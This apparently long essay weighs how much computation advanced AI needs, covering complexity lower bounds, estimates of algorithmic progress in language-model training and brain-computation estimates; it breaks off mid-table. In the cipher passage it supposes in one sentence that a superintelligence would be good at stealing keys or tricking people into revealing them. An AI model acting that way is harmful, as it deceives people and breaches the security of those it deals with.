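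Their study leaves out much of what matters in AI. It covers only exact algorithms and does not count gains from spreading work across more chips or using less memory. It also ignores constant factors, such as the difference between n² steps and 10n² steps. The researchers checked this simplification on 65% of the families and found that it made little difference overall. Fast matrix multiplication is an important exception. Its best-known algorithms save work only on matrices larger than anyone uses, although Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has found a small saving on matrices of practical size.

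### Ways round a lower bound

People seldom need to solve the exact problem that a lower bound describes. A delivery company loses little if its route is 1% longer than the shortest, so it can use an approximate method. It may also never meet the hardest cases. In 2006, researchers found the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest, although the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. If the company drives between the same towns every week, it can work out the distances once and store them. It can also avoid the problem by asking its customers to collect their parcels. How much these changes help depends on the task.

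Chess has about 10^44 legal positions. At one position per operation, the New Carlisle data centre would need about 2 × 10^15 years to examine them all, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. But nobody has proved that perfect play requires examining every position. Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play leads to a draw by examining roughly 10^14 of them. With the same five-millionfold reduction, chess would still take the data centre some 400 million years. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem doesn't settle how much work ordinary chess needs, because it concerns boards of growing size and ordinary chess is played on only one size.

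A phone is powerful enough for superhuman, though not perfect, chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero played far better while examining fewer than 100,000 a second, because it had learned which moves were worth considering. It did much more arithmetic for each position, however, so the comparison somewhat overstates its efficiency. Programmers have also worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and chess programs can look up the results in tables that fit in less than 20 terabytes.

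Proteins are a more useful example, because their shapes matter in medicine and predicting them looked hopeless for a long time. If each of a hundred links in a chain could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. Finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in simplified models. Physical simulation avoids trying every shape, but it must advance in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that takes a thousandth of a second to fold therefore takes about 500 billion steps, each of which requires calculating the forces on thousands of atoms.

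AlphaFold often predicts the final shape in minutes on a single chip. Natural proteins are far from random, because evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably, and AlphaFold exploits this. It also learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades. Its task is easier than the simulation's, since it predicts only where the chain ends up and not how it gets there. AlphaFold is the best evidence here that a daunting calculation may be unnecessary, although a system without those laboratory results would have had much less to learn from.

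None of these methods does much against a sound cipher. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values (about 3 × 10^38). If the New Carlisle site could test one key per operation, it would need about 3 billion years on average to find the right one. Approximation doesn't help, because a cipher's designers ensure that a key with even one wrong bit produces nonsense. They also try to remove any structure that an attacker could exploit. A table of all the keys would be far too large to store. A quantum computer would need only about 10^19 tests, but a 256-bit key raises that to about 3 × 10^38. Dividing the work among a trillion quantum computers would make that search only a million times faster.

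Confidence in the standard ciphers comes from experience. Nobody has proved that they have no hidden weakness, and a proof that breaking them must take exponential time as keys grow would also show that P does not equal NP. Much of modern cryptography relied on the assumption that factoring is hard, but Shor's algorithm showed that a large enough quantum computer could do it efficiently. The one-time pad is an exception because it has been proved secure. Its random key is as long as the message and is used only once, so an intercepted text fits every possible message of that length equally well. An attacker could still steal the key or trick someone into revealing it, and a superintelligence would probably be good at both.

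Long-range weather forecasts fail more from lack of information than from lack of computation. Small errors in measurements of the atmosphere grow until a forecast for a particular day is no better than the seasonal average. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend forecasts by about 20 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real gain would be smaller, because the smallest disturbances grow fastest. Each improvement in measurement would then add less time than the last, and daily forecasts would be limited to a few weeks at most, however good the instruments.

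Scientists still dispute exactly where that limit lies. Within it, approximation works very well. AI models can now produce a ten-day forecast in about a minute on one chip, while older physical simulations need a supercomputer. Forecasters can also predict broader patterns, such as whether next winter will be wetter than usual. But if Lorenz was right, no algorithm can predict whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon six months from now.

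### Why no bound exists for intelligence

Proven bounds are rare even for problems much simpler than intelligence. Any program that multiplies two n × n matrices has to read about n² numbers, and the best known method takes about n^2.372 operations. Nobody knows how much of that gap a better method could close. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all yes-or-no functions of n bits need exponentially large circuits. But for any specific problem in NP, the best proven bound for general circuits is only slightly more than three logic gates per bit of input.

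Intelligence isn't defined precisely enough for anyone to state a lower bound on the work it needs. A lower bound requires an exact description of the inputs and of what counts as a correct output. Sherry and Thompson left out progress in computer chess ratings and weather prediction because these lack either a mathematically defined problem or answers that anyone can verify as optimal. "Do research better than any human" is much vaguer than either. Someone could try to prove a bound for a precisely defined test, but a system might be highly intelligent without passing it.

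These theorems alone therefore can't prove either side right. Critics who cite NP-hardness must still show that a superintelligence would need exact answers in the worst cases, and chess and proteins suggest that it often wouldn't. Defenders can't rely on the 27,000-fold gain in sorting without showing that today's AI resembles the obvious method rather than merge sort.

However, a given machine provably has a best possible program for any fixed test with a time limit. A machine with M bits of memory can hold at most 2^M different contents, and any program it runs must be one of them. The number of programs is therefore finite, so at least one must get the highest score on the test. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, or 6.4 × 10^11 bits, so the number of possible contents has about 190 billion digits.

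This argument proves that a ceiling exists but not where it is, because it doesn't depend on what the programs do. It would be equally valid if the best possible program were 10% better than today's or a trillion times better. Nobody can find the ceiling by trying every program either, because just 300 bits can be arranged in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe.

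## How much computation better algorithms have saved in AI

Nobody knows how efficient AI can become, so forecasters have relied mostly on past savings. In the best-known estimate, Anson Ho and colleagues concluded in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given loss about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the requirement halved roughly every eight months, a nearly threefold saving each year. By comparison, Moore's law would have given about a 32-fold gain in ten years.

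Their method was statistical. They collected published results for hundreds of language models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the irreducible loss and the other letters are constants. They then let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

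Here Y is the model's year, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the compute needed for a fixed loss shrinks by a factor of e^(a+b) each year. If a year's progress made each parameter as useful as 1.4 old ones and each token as useful as two old ones, a developer could reach the same loss with 2.8 times less compute.

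The formula counts any improvement not explained by model size or the amount of data as algorithmic progress, without identifying particular inventions. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is false. If researchers published small models only when their methods were unusually good, small training runs would look too successful, extra compute would seem to matter less than it does, and the formula would overestimate algorithmic progress. It would underestimate that progress if the richest developers had the best methods. Parker Whitfill raised this problem in 2025. Ho, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calls it a potentially devastating rebuttal and accepts that the true growth could be up to nine times slower.

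The measured saving also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the saving looks small for an easy target, because an old method can reach it with a little more compute, and enormous for a demanding one, which an old method might need almost unlimited compute to reach.

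### Why newer estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports published estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. These include the 2024 figure, a second estimate by Ho with other colleagues, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The highest is from Aaron Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*.

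| Estimate | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher (2025) | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Scher's, for instance, surrounds his overall guess of 20× for the following year.

Scher used a more direct method than the 2024 formula. He took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each score, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute by release date. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average across scores.

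The rates vary widely between individual lines because each line depends on a handful of models released within a few months. The compute needed fell about twofold a year for a score of 50 and almost 30,000-fold for a score of 45. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold.

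A commenter on Scher's post objected that he had started from models such as Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter conceded the point but still distrusted a method whose results varied so much.

Scher notes that he measured the saving for developers catching up to a level of ability that another developer had already reached. Those who follow know that the level is possible, may find out how it was reached and can use the first model's output to train their own. The saving is much harder to measure for models that advance the frontier, because nobody has trained a model on the scale of 2026 with the methods of 2012.

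In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. That is roughly a thirtyfold saving, but only if we exclude the compute used to train BERT. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to distill, so distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't produce new ones.

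Other things inflate the rate of catching up. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions sometimes leak into the training data. Many recent models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so some of the drop in training compute needed for a given score comes from using more inference compute.

Ho's own best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This estimate includes post-training, which turns a model that has learned to predict text into a useful assistant or problem solver. Most published estimates measure pre-training, the earlier and historically larger stage, because developers disclose little about the compute they use in post-training.

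### How much of the saving came from data

A tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to explain by new algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient. But Ho observes that the two models' designs don't look different enough to account for that.

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that most of the savings come from better training data. Developers once trained on largely unsorted web pages, but now they filter their data heavily, choose the mixture to suit particular tasks and add synthetic data written by other models. Millidge also sees newer signs of progress in the algorithms themselves, including a more compact form of attention at DeepSeek and a training method called Muon that has begun to displace the standard one.

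In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo-2's. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed to match the old performance by a factor of 12, while the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

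Changing both together reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, well below the other estimates. One reason is that the experiment excluded synthetic data, post-training and any savings that appear only in larger training runs. The tests also measured general knowledge of the kind found on English web pages, and different data would probably have worked better for a test of programming.

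Better data may also help large models less. Useless text takes up much of a small model's limited capacity, while a large model has room to absorb it along with good text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Filtering could therefore help a system with few chips more than it helps a leading developer. But most of the collections that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same archive of web pages, and selection can improve a fixed body of text only so much.

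### Testing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold saving through ablation experiments, which involve removing or replacing one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They replaced one component of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

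Most of the savings were small:

- A newer activation function, the simple calculation that each artificial neuron applies to its input, saved a factor of 1.17.
- A newer way of telling the model where each token stands in the text saved 1.44.
- Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range, and doing it earlier in each layer saved 1.87.
- AdamW, now the usual method of adjusting parameters during training, saved 1.67 over a simpler method.
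- Different schedules for how fast the parameters change made a difference of less than 5%.

The improvements also saved less computation together than their separate savings would predict. Multiplying the separate factors, including the one for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, predicts a total saving by a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM, they measured a factor of 7.9. For the changes made since the first transformers, the predicted factor was 3.55 and the measured one was 1.33.

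They suggest that the parts of a modern system depend on one another. A modern car with a Model T engine would perform worse than the Model T itself, so testing the old engine this way would overstate how much improvements in engines have contributed. The results of Patel and Han show a similar shortfall. Their separate savings of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to about 44-fold, but 1.57-fold a year for six years comes to only 15-fold. Combining the methods from ten papers that each report a twofold saving is therefore unlikely to produce a thousandfold saving.

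Some improvements were too hard to test in small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They used a factor of 3 for better data, about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture of experts, a design that divides part of the network into specialised sections and uses only a few of them for each token. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these factors give about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

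### Savings that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing factor comes from improvements whose savings grow with compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does. In their fits, reducible loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, so the transformer benefited more from each increase.

The transformer's advantage grows with scale because those two exponents differ. If an LSTM trained with compute C and a transformer trained with compute C′ reach the same loss, C′ grows as C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The saving, C/C′, therefore grows as about C^0.28. On the fitted curves, an LSTM needs about a hundred times as much compute to reach an adjusted loss of 2.5 as to reach 3.4. Over that range, the transformer's advantage should grow about 3.6-fold, which is close to the measured rise from 7.9 to 29.

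The other scale-dependent improvement was the switch from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and roughly 130 at 10^26. The last figure is hypothetical because it assumes that someone would have followed the Kaplan rule at that scale.

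They took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023 and reconstructed the total saving since the LSTM:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of Ho and colleagues. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could explain the gap.

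The estimated total saving of 3,360 is uncertain because it extrapolates from small experiments. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days in total on eight old graphics chips. Reaching the budgets of 2023 meant extending the curves by roughly five orders of magnitude. With the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, making the gap between their exponents 25% smaller or larger would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. It is more certain that two changes supplied most of the measured saving, because that result held under all these variations.

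In the ablations, the small changes made to pre-training up to 2023 added up to little, which also counts against a common account of how AI improves. Genewein and colleagues, for instance, attribute the efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer. But the ablations did not cover post-training, where most of the recent progress has been.

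Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed the same division between kinds of improvement. They called an improvement compute-independent if it helps small models as well as large ones, and compute-dependent if it helps only when compute is plentiful. Josephson, a member of the group, describes the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). The group added improvements to a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, and three compute-independent ones together gave a gain of about 3.5. One of the three, FlashAttention, runs the usual attention calculation faster without reducing the number of operations, so the figure probably includes some time saved as well as arithmetic.

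They estimated a 10- to 50-fold gain from the transformer at large scale. Another compute-dependent improvement is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. It gave no gain in training their small model, but memory becomes a severe constraint in large ones. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent improvements. That figure is much less certain than the measured ones, because the group tested only one size of model and relied on published accounts to decide which improvements depend on scale. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence on this point.

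The true dependence on scale could be even stronger than they found, because they assumed that mixture of experts always reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2. Forethought cites one study that estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the advantage grows with compute.

### How far ingenuity has replaced compute

Suppose a new method gives a gain of 10 in a run of 10^19 FLOP, and its gain grows as compute to the power 0.15. In a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is ten million times as large, the gain is

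10 × (10^7)^0.15 ≈ 112

A leading developer would report a 112-fold improvement in efficiency. A system with only enough chips for the smaller run would get a tenfold improvement from the same idea. The remaining factor of 11 comes from applying the idea with more compute.

A large part of the historical saving was probably of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress they examined might amount to a factor of only about 20, which is less than hardware improved over a decade. Forethought quotes a projection from the same study of a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose budgets kept growing. For a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the projected gain was 155-fold, nearly all of it from the switch to the transformer. In a later analysis, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimated progress at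 fixed data and model size to be around 1.6-fold a year.

Developers had to buy more hardware to get much of the 22,000-fold saving, so better algorithms alone did not replace that much hardware. With no new chips, the part of the saving that comes from larger training runs would stop, so extrapolating the whole trend would overestimate future savings.

A system with a fixed stock of chips could still gain a lot from better algorithms. Today's developers train at around 10^26 FLOP or more, and a system restricted to their chips would keep the full advantage that the transformer has at that scale. It could also benefit immediately from any new method that works well only in very large runs. Forethought argues that scale dependence could therefore raise estimates of future progress as well as lower them. The methods that become useful at 10^26 FLOP may be more or less valuable than those that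 became useful at 10^20, and past experience is a poor guide to which. Finding these methods may require large experiments.

Recent progress also doesn't fully fit the scale-dependent account. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his essay although training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is a more natural explanation. Another likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This probably also depends on scale, because a model that almost never succeeds produces little for training to strengthen. Forethought thinks strong scale dependence is likely here too, but no experiment has measured it as cleanly as in pre-training.

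US export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, but the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s. Meta used eleven times as many, 30.8 million, on the more powerful H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek achieved much of this saving with mixture of experts, a more compact form of attention and less precise arithmetic. The most important of these methods work best at large scale, as Josephson points out, so a much poorer developer could not have expected the same saving.

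### The falling price of a fixed ability

The cost of running models has also fallen. This is easier to observe than changes in training compute because companies sell access to their models by the token, so anyone can work out the price of reaching a given benchmark score. Genewein and colleagues cite one study in which that price fell 5- to 10-fold a year and another in which it fell 13-fold.

Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and sellers accept lower profits to win customers. The first study, *Price of Progress* by Gundlach and others, tried to remove both effects. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, it looked only at open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can offer the same open model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. The study then divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware prices. For example, if the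 price of using open models drops 4.5-fold in a year and hardware becomes 1.5 times cheaper, better software accounts for a threefold saving. The researchers estimated that the actual saving was about threefold a year.

That happens to match the 2024 training estimate, but the two figures measure different things. A company can use extra compute to distil a large model into a small one, which increases the total compute used in training but reduces the compute needed for each reply. At a threefold improvement each year, the same chips could run 27 times as many copies of a given model after three years. A data centre could then do much more work, though each copy would be no more capable than before.

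### Replacing training with longer inference

A developer can also save training compute by letting a model work longer on each problem. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, improved as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute, but each answer took much more inference compute. Scores on these benchmarks tend to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each further equal improvement requires several times as many tokens as the last.

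In 2021, Andy Jones found that for programs that play the board game Hex, ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much computation during play. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often people use the model. Suppose the same rate held for a chatbot that takes 10^26 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP to produce a reply. Training it with a tenth of the compute would save 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but each reply would need an extra 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP. The extra computation would cancel the saving after about 64 billion replies, or 64 for each of a billion users. A laboratory that wanted answers to a million hard research questions would use up only a tiny fraction of the saving.

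Longer inference can't make up for every weakness in training. Suppose each attempt at a problem takes 10^14 FLOP, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, three thousand attempts would produce a solution with a probability of about 95% and take only 3 × 10^17 FLOP. If it succeeds once in a trillion attempts, finding a solution would take an expected 10^26 FLOP, as much as training the model took.

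## How little computation intelligence might need

To estimate how much more efficient AI could become, forecasters often compare it with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. A single H100 chip can draw 35 times as much. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours of energy in its first 30 years, while Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took roughly 310,000 megawatt-hours.

General intelligence can therefore run on very little power, at least in living tissue. It is harder to tell whether it can run on little arithmetic, because neurons don't perform floating-point operations. Researchers have to estimate how many operations a computer would need to do the brain's work, and two of the best-known estimates differ by a factor of a million.

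### Four ways to measure a brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

He relies most on counting the signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for the whole brain.

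Carlsmith compared this range with estimates from three other methods. For the first, he took the computation used by existing programs that can roughly do the work of parts of the visual system, and scaled it up to the whole brain. He gives these results less weight, because nobody fully understands what the visual cortex does and the retina is unlike the rest of the brain. The second method uses Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain's 20 watts can therefore power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP that a computer would need to replace it, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second must be enough to match the brain. The third method, which he only sketched, is based on how much information neurons send each other.

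He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10%. If 10^15 is enough, one H100 at its peak could match the computation of about two brains, and the New Carlisle data centre, running at 30% of its peak, could match nearly half a million. At that rate, it could perform the computation of a 30-year human life in about half an hour.

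Carlsmith warns that these are back-of-the-envelope numbers. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he thinks the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. He assumed that the computer would have all the memory and bandwidth it needed. He estimated how much computation would be enough, which is easier to show than how much is necessary. A method unlike the brain's might need far less, and the software that makes 10^15 enough might be very hard to write.

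### The case for a much higher number

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who works on making neural networks efficient, estimated that the brain performs about 10^21 FLOP per second (Dettmers, 2015). He argued that older estimates treat a neuron as a simple switch, when it behaves more like a small neural network. Most of a neuron's synapses are on branching fibres called dendrites, which can produce electrical spikes of their own and so process signals before they reach the cell body. His model also lets each calculation draw on the last five moments of activity, because electric charge lingers in the cell.

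The estimate comes from a single multiplication:

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10^21

The first two numbers are the number of neurons in the brain and the updates each makes per second. The first bracket covers 10,000 synapses per neuron at five recent moments, and the second covers 50 dendrites with five branches each, also at five moments. Dettmers regards the result as a lower bound because it leaves out learning, changes in gene activity and the brain's many non-neuronal cells. He concluded that runaway AI progress was unlikely this century. By his estimate, New Carlisle running at 30% of its peak would perform less than half as much computation as one brain.

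Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, disputes Dettmers's multiplication in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* (2021). He points out that it pairs every synapse on a neuron with every branch, although most synapses sit on some other branch. A sensible program would calculate what happens at each synapse, then combine the results branch by branch. It would add 10,000 and 250 instead of multiplying them, which cuts the work about 240-fold. It could also keep a running summary of the neuron's state instead of pairing each of five past moments with five others, cutting the work by another factor of 25. Because most synapses are idle at any given moment, the work falls by roughly another factor of ten.

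Byrnes puts the combined reduction at about 50,000-fold. He uses this figure only to argue against 10^21, and defers to Carlsmith for an actual estimate. Dettmers has stood by his number, though in a 2025 essay he bases his case against superintelligence more on the limits of chips.

 

Even a correct count of the brain's operations would be a lower bound only for machines that work as the brain does. Dettmers thinks it arrogant to expect much better algorithms than the brain's. He argues that neurons need so much energy that early humans could feed a brain this size only after they learned to cook, so evolution must have got as much thinking as possible out of every calorie. This is good evidence that the brain uses energy efficiently, but weaker evidence that it uses operations efficiently, because evolution had to build with slow cells. A commenter on Byrnes's post adds another constraint,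 which is that the brain has to fit through the birth canal.

The amount of computation needed for intelligence could depend heavily on what the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is for. Dettmers believes it carries out almost all of the brain's computation. Byrnes believes it exists largely to make up for how slowly neurons send signals. If Byrnes is right, a chip, which sends signals much faster, could skip much of the work that Dettmers counts.

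### Doing the same job with less work

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that simulating neurons is a wasteful way to achieve what neurons do. Byrnes compares it to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which takes vastly more work than the few steps the laptop needs to multiply them directly.

He gives a real example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly on a PC needed a 3-gigahertz processor, a thousand times as fast. Yet 25-megahertz PCs of the 1990s could play the same games through imperfect imitations that most players would have found good enough.

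Byrnes therefore adjusts Carlsmith's estimate downwards. He assumes 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second, at one FLOP each, and thinks that implementing the brain's learning methods directly might save a further factor of 100. He treats 10^14 FLOP per second as a cautious upper bound, which is close to the 8.3 × 10^13 that an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can perform. He gives a 75% chance that, after people had spent about three years refining a working design, one gaming PC with this card could run an AI at human speed that is as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann.

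He admits that he states his factor of 100 without justification. When he wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 3,000 times his bound. He suggests that the forecasters may have been thinking of a less efficient system that passes a much easier test. His biggest worry is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses to save computation, and will make up for it with more chips.

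Chess provides some evidence that intelligence might need less computation than a brain performs. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, observed in 2018 that a program can play far better than any human with a network much smaller than an insect's brain. Byrnes checks this by comparing AlphaZero's network, which probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, with a honey bee's brain, which has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought that a mind no more sophisticated than a crow's might outdo people at science if it were designed for science, since evolution never selected humans for that. But a chess program can practise against itself millions of times because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and science doesn't allow that kind of practice.

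### A trillionfold improvement?

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) used the brain to estimate how much more efficient AI software could become. They estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 FLOP per second for about 30 years. They assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29 FLOP to train, because they expected the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 to match the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, a human would learn with 100,000 times less computation than GPT-6.

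They then added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for learning better than a human's, which gave a total of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Tom Houlden, lowered the top of the added range to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. That change makes the total 9 to 15 and the midpoint 12, a trillionfold improvement.

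The assumed 10^29 FLOP was far too high for the models that developers have trained so far. New Carlisle would need about six and a half years to perform that many operations at 30% of its peak, and all the chips that OpenAI could use at the end of 2025 would need about three. The largest published estimate for a training run is still Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Starting from there, the calculation becomes

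log10(5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^24) ≈ 2.7

and the total falls to between 6.7 and 12.7, with a midpoint of 9.7. Developers have not disclosed what their leading models of 2026 took. If one of them took ten times as much as Grok 4, the first step would be 3.7.

Correcting the starting point removes more than two of the original orders of magnitude, but we learn nothing new about algorithms from it. The gap also has a clear meaning only if the trained system matches a human. If Grok 4 falls short of a human expert overall, matching one with today's methods would presumably take more training, and the gap would be wider than 2.7 orders of magnitude.

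Forethought specifies that the added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude describe how far ability could rise with training compute held fixed. A headroom of 12.7 orders can't mean that someone could train today's best model with that much less compute, because that would be 10^14 FLOP, about as much as a chatbot now uses for one reply. Forethought adds in a footnote that the room to reduce compute while holding ability fixed could be much smaller, because the reductions eventually run into hard limits. Judging whether a few chips could replace a data centre requires an estimate of that smaller room, and nobody has made one.

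### How firm the comparison with the brain is

The first step depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. The table uses 10^9 seconds of learning and Grok 4's training compute.

| Brain's computation (FLOP per second) | Lifetime of learning (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compared with a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
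| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times as much |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 2,000 times less |

Within Carlsmith's main range alone, AI training uses anywhere from about as much computation as a human childhood to nearly five orders of magnitude more. On Dettmers's figure, it already uses less.

The comparison also assumes that a FLOP in an AI system does as much useful work as a FLOP's worth of activity in a brain. Forethought chose this assumption partly because it fitted the paper's definition of an AI that can automate research. Byrnes tried to test it with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex handles language and concepts, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. On his 10^14 figure, that thought uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimated that a comparable step of GPT-3, including learning from it, uses 3 × 10^11, a tenth as much. The usual rule of six operations per parameter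 gives about 10^12 for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, or about a third as much as the thought. Either way, one step of GPT-3 may achieve much less than a human thought.

The comparison also depends on whether evolution counts as training, since a newborn's brain comes with a structure that evolution tested over a vast number of lives. If it does count, and a million lifetimes stand in for it, the total for a human rises to 10^30 FLOP and the gap disappears. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out most of what evolution supplied by trial and error. In his view, it is mainly a network layout and some settings for learning. The genome limits its size to less than a gigabyte (three billion letters at two bits each), but even a short design can take an enormous search to find.

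Counting evolution for the brain would also mean counting the equivalent for AI. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP figure for Grok 4 leaves out decades of research on neural networks, the experiments that shaped the final run, and the work of the people who wrote the text the model learned from. Leaving out the search for a design on both sides is reasonable when estimating how much computation a known design needs, but it is little help in estimating how much someone would use to find a design as good as the brain's.

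### Where the other orders of magnitude come from

Forethought reaches the gains beyond human learning by multiplying seven guesses:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data | 10 to 100,000 |
| Spending more time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
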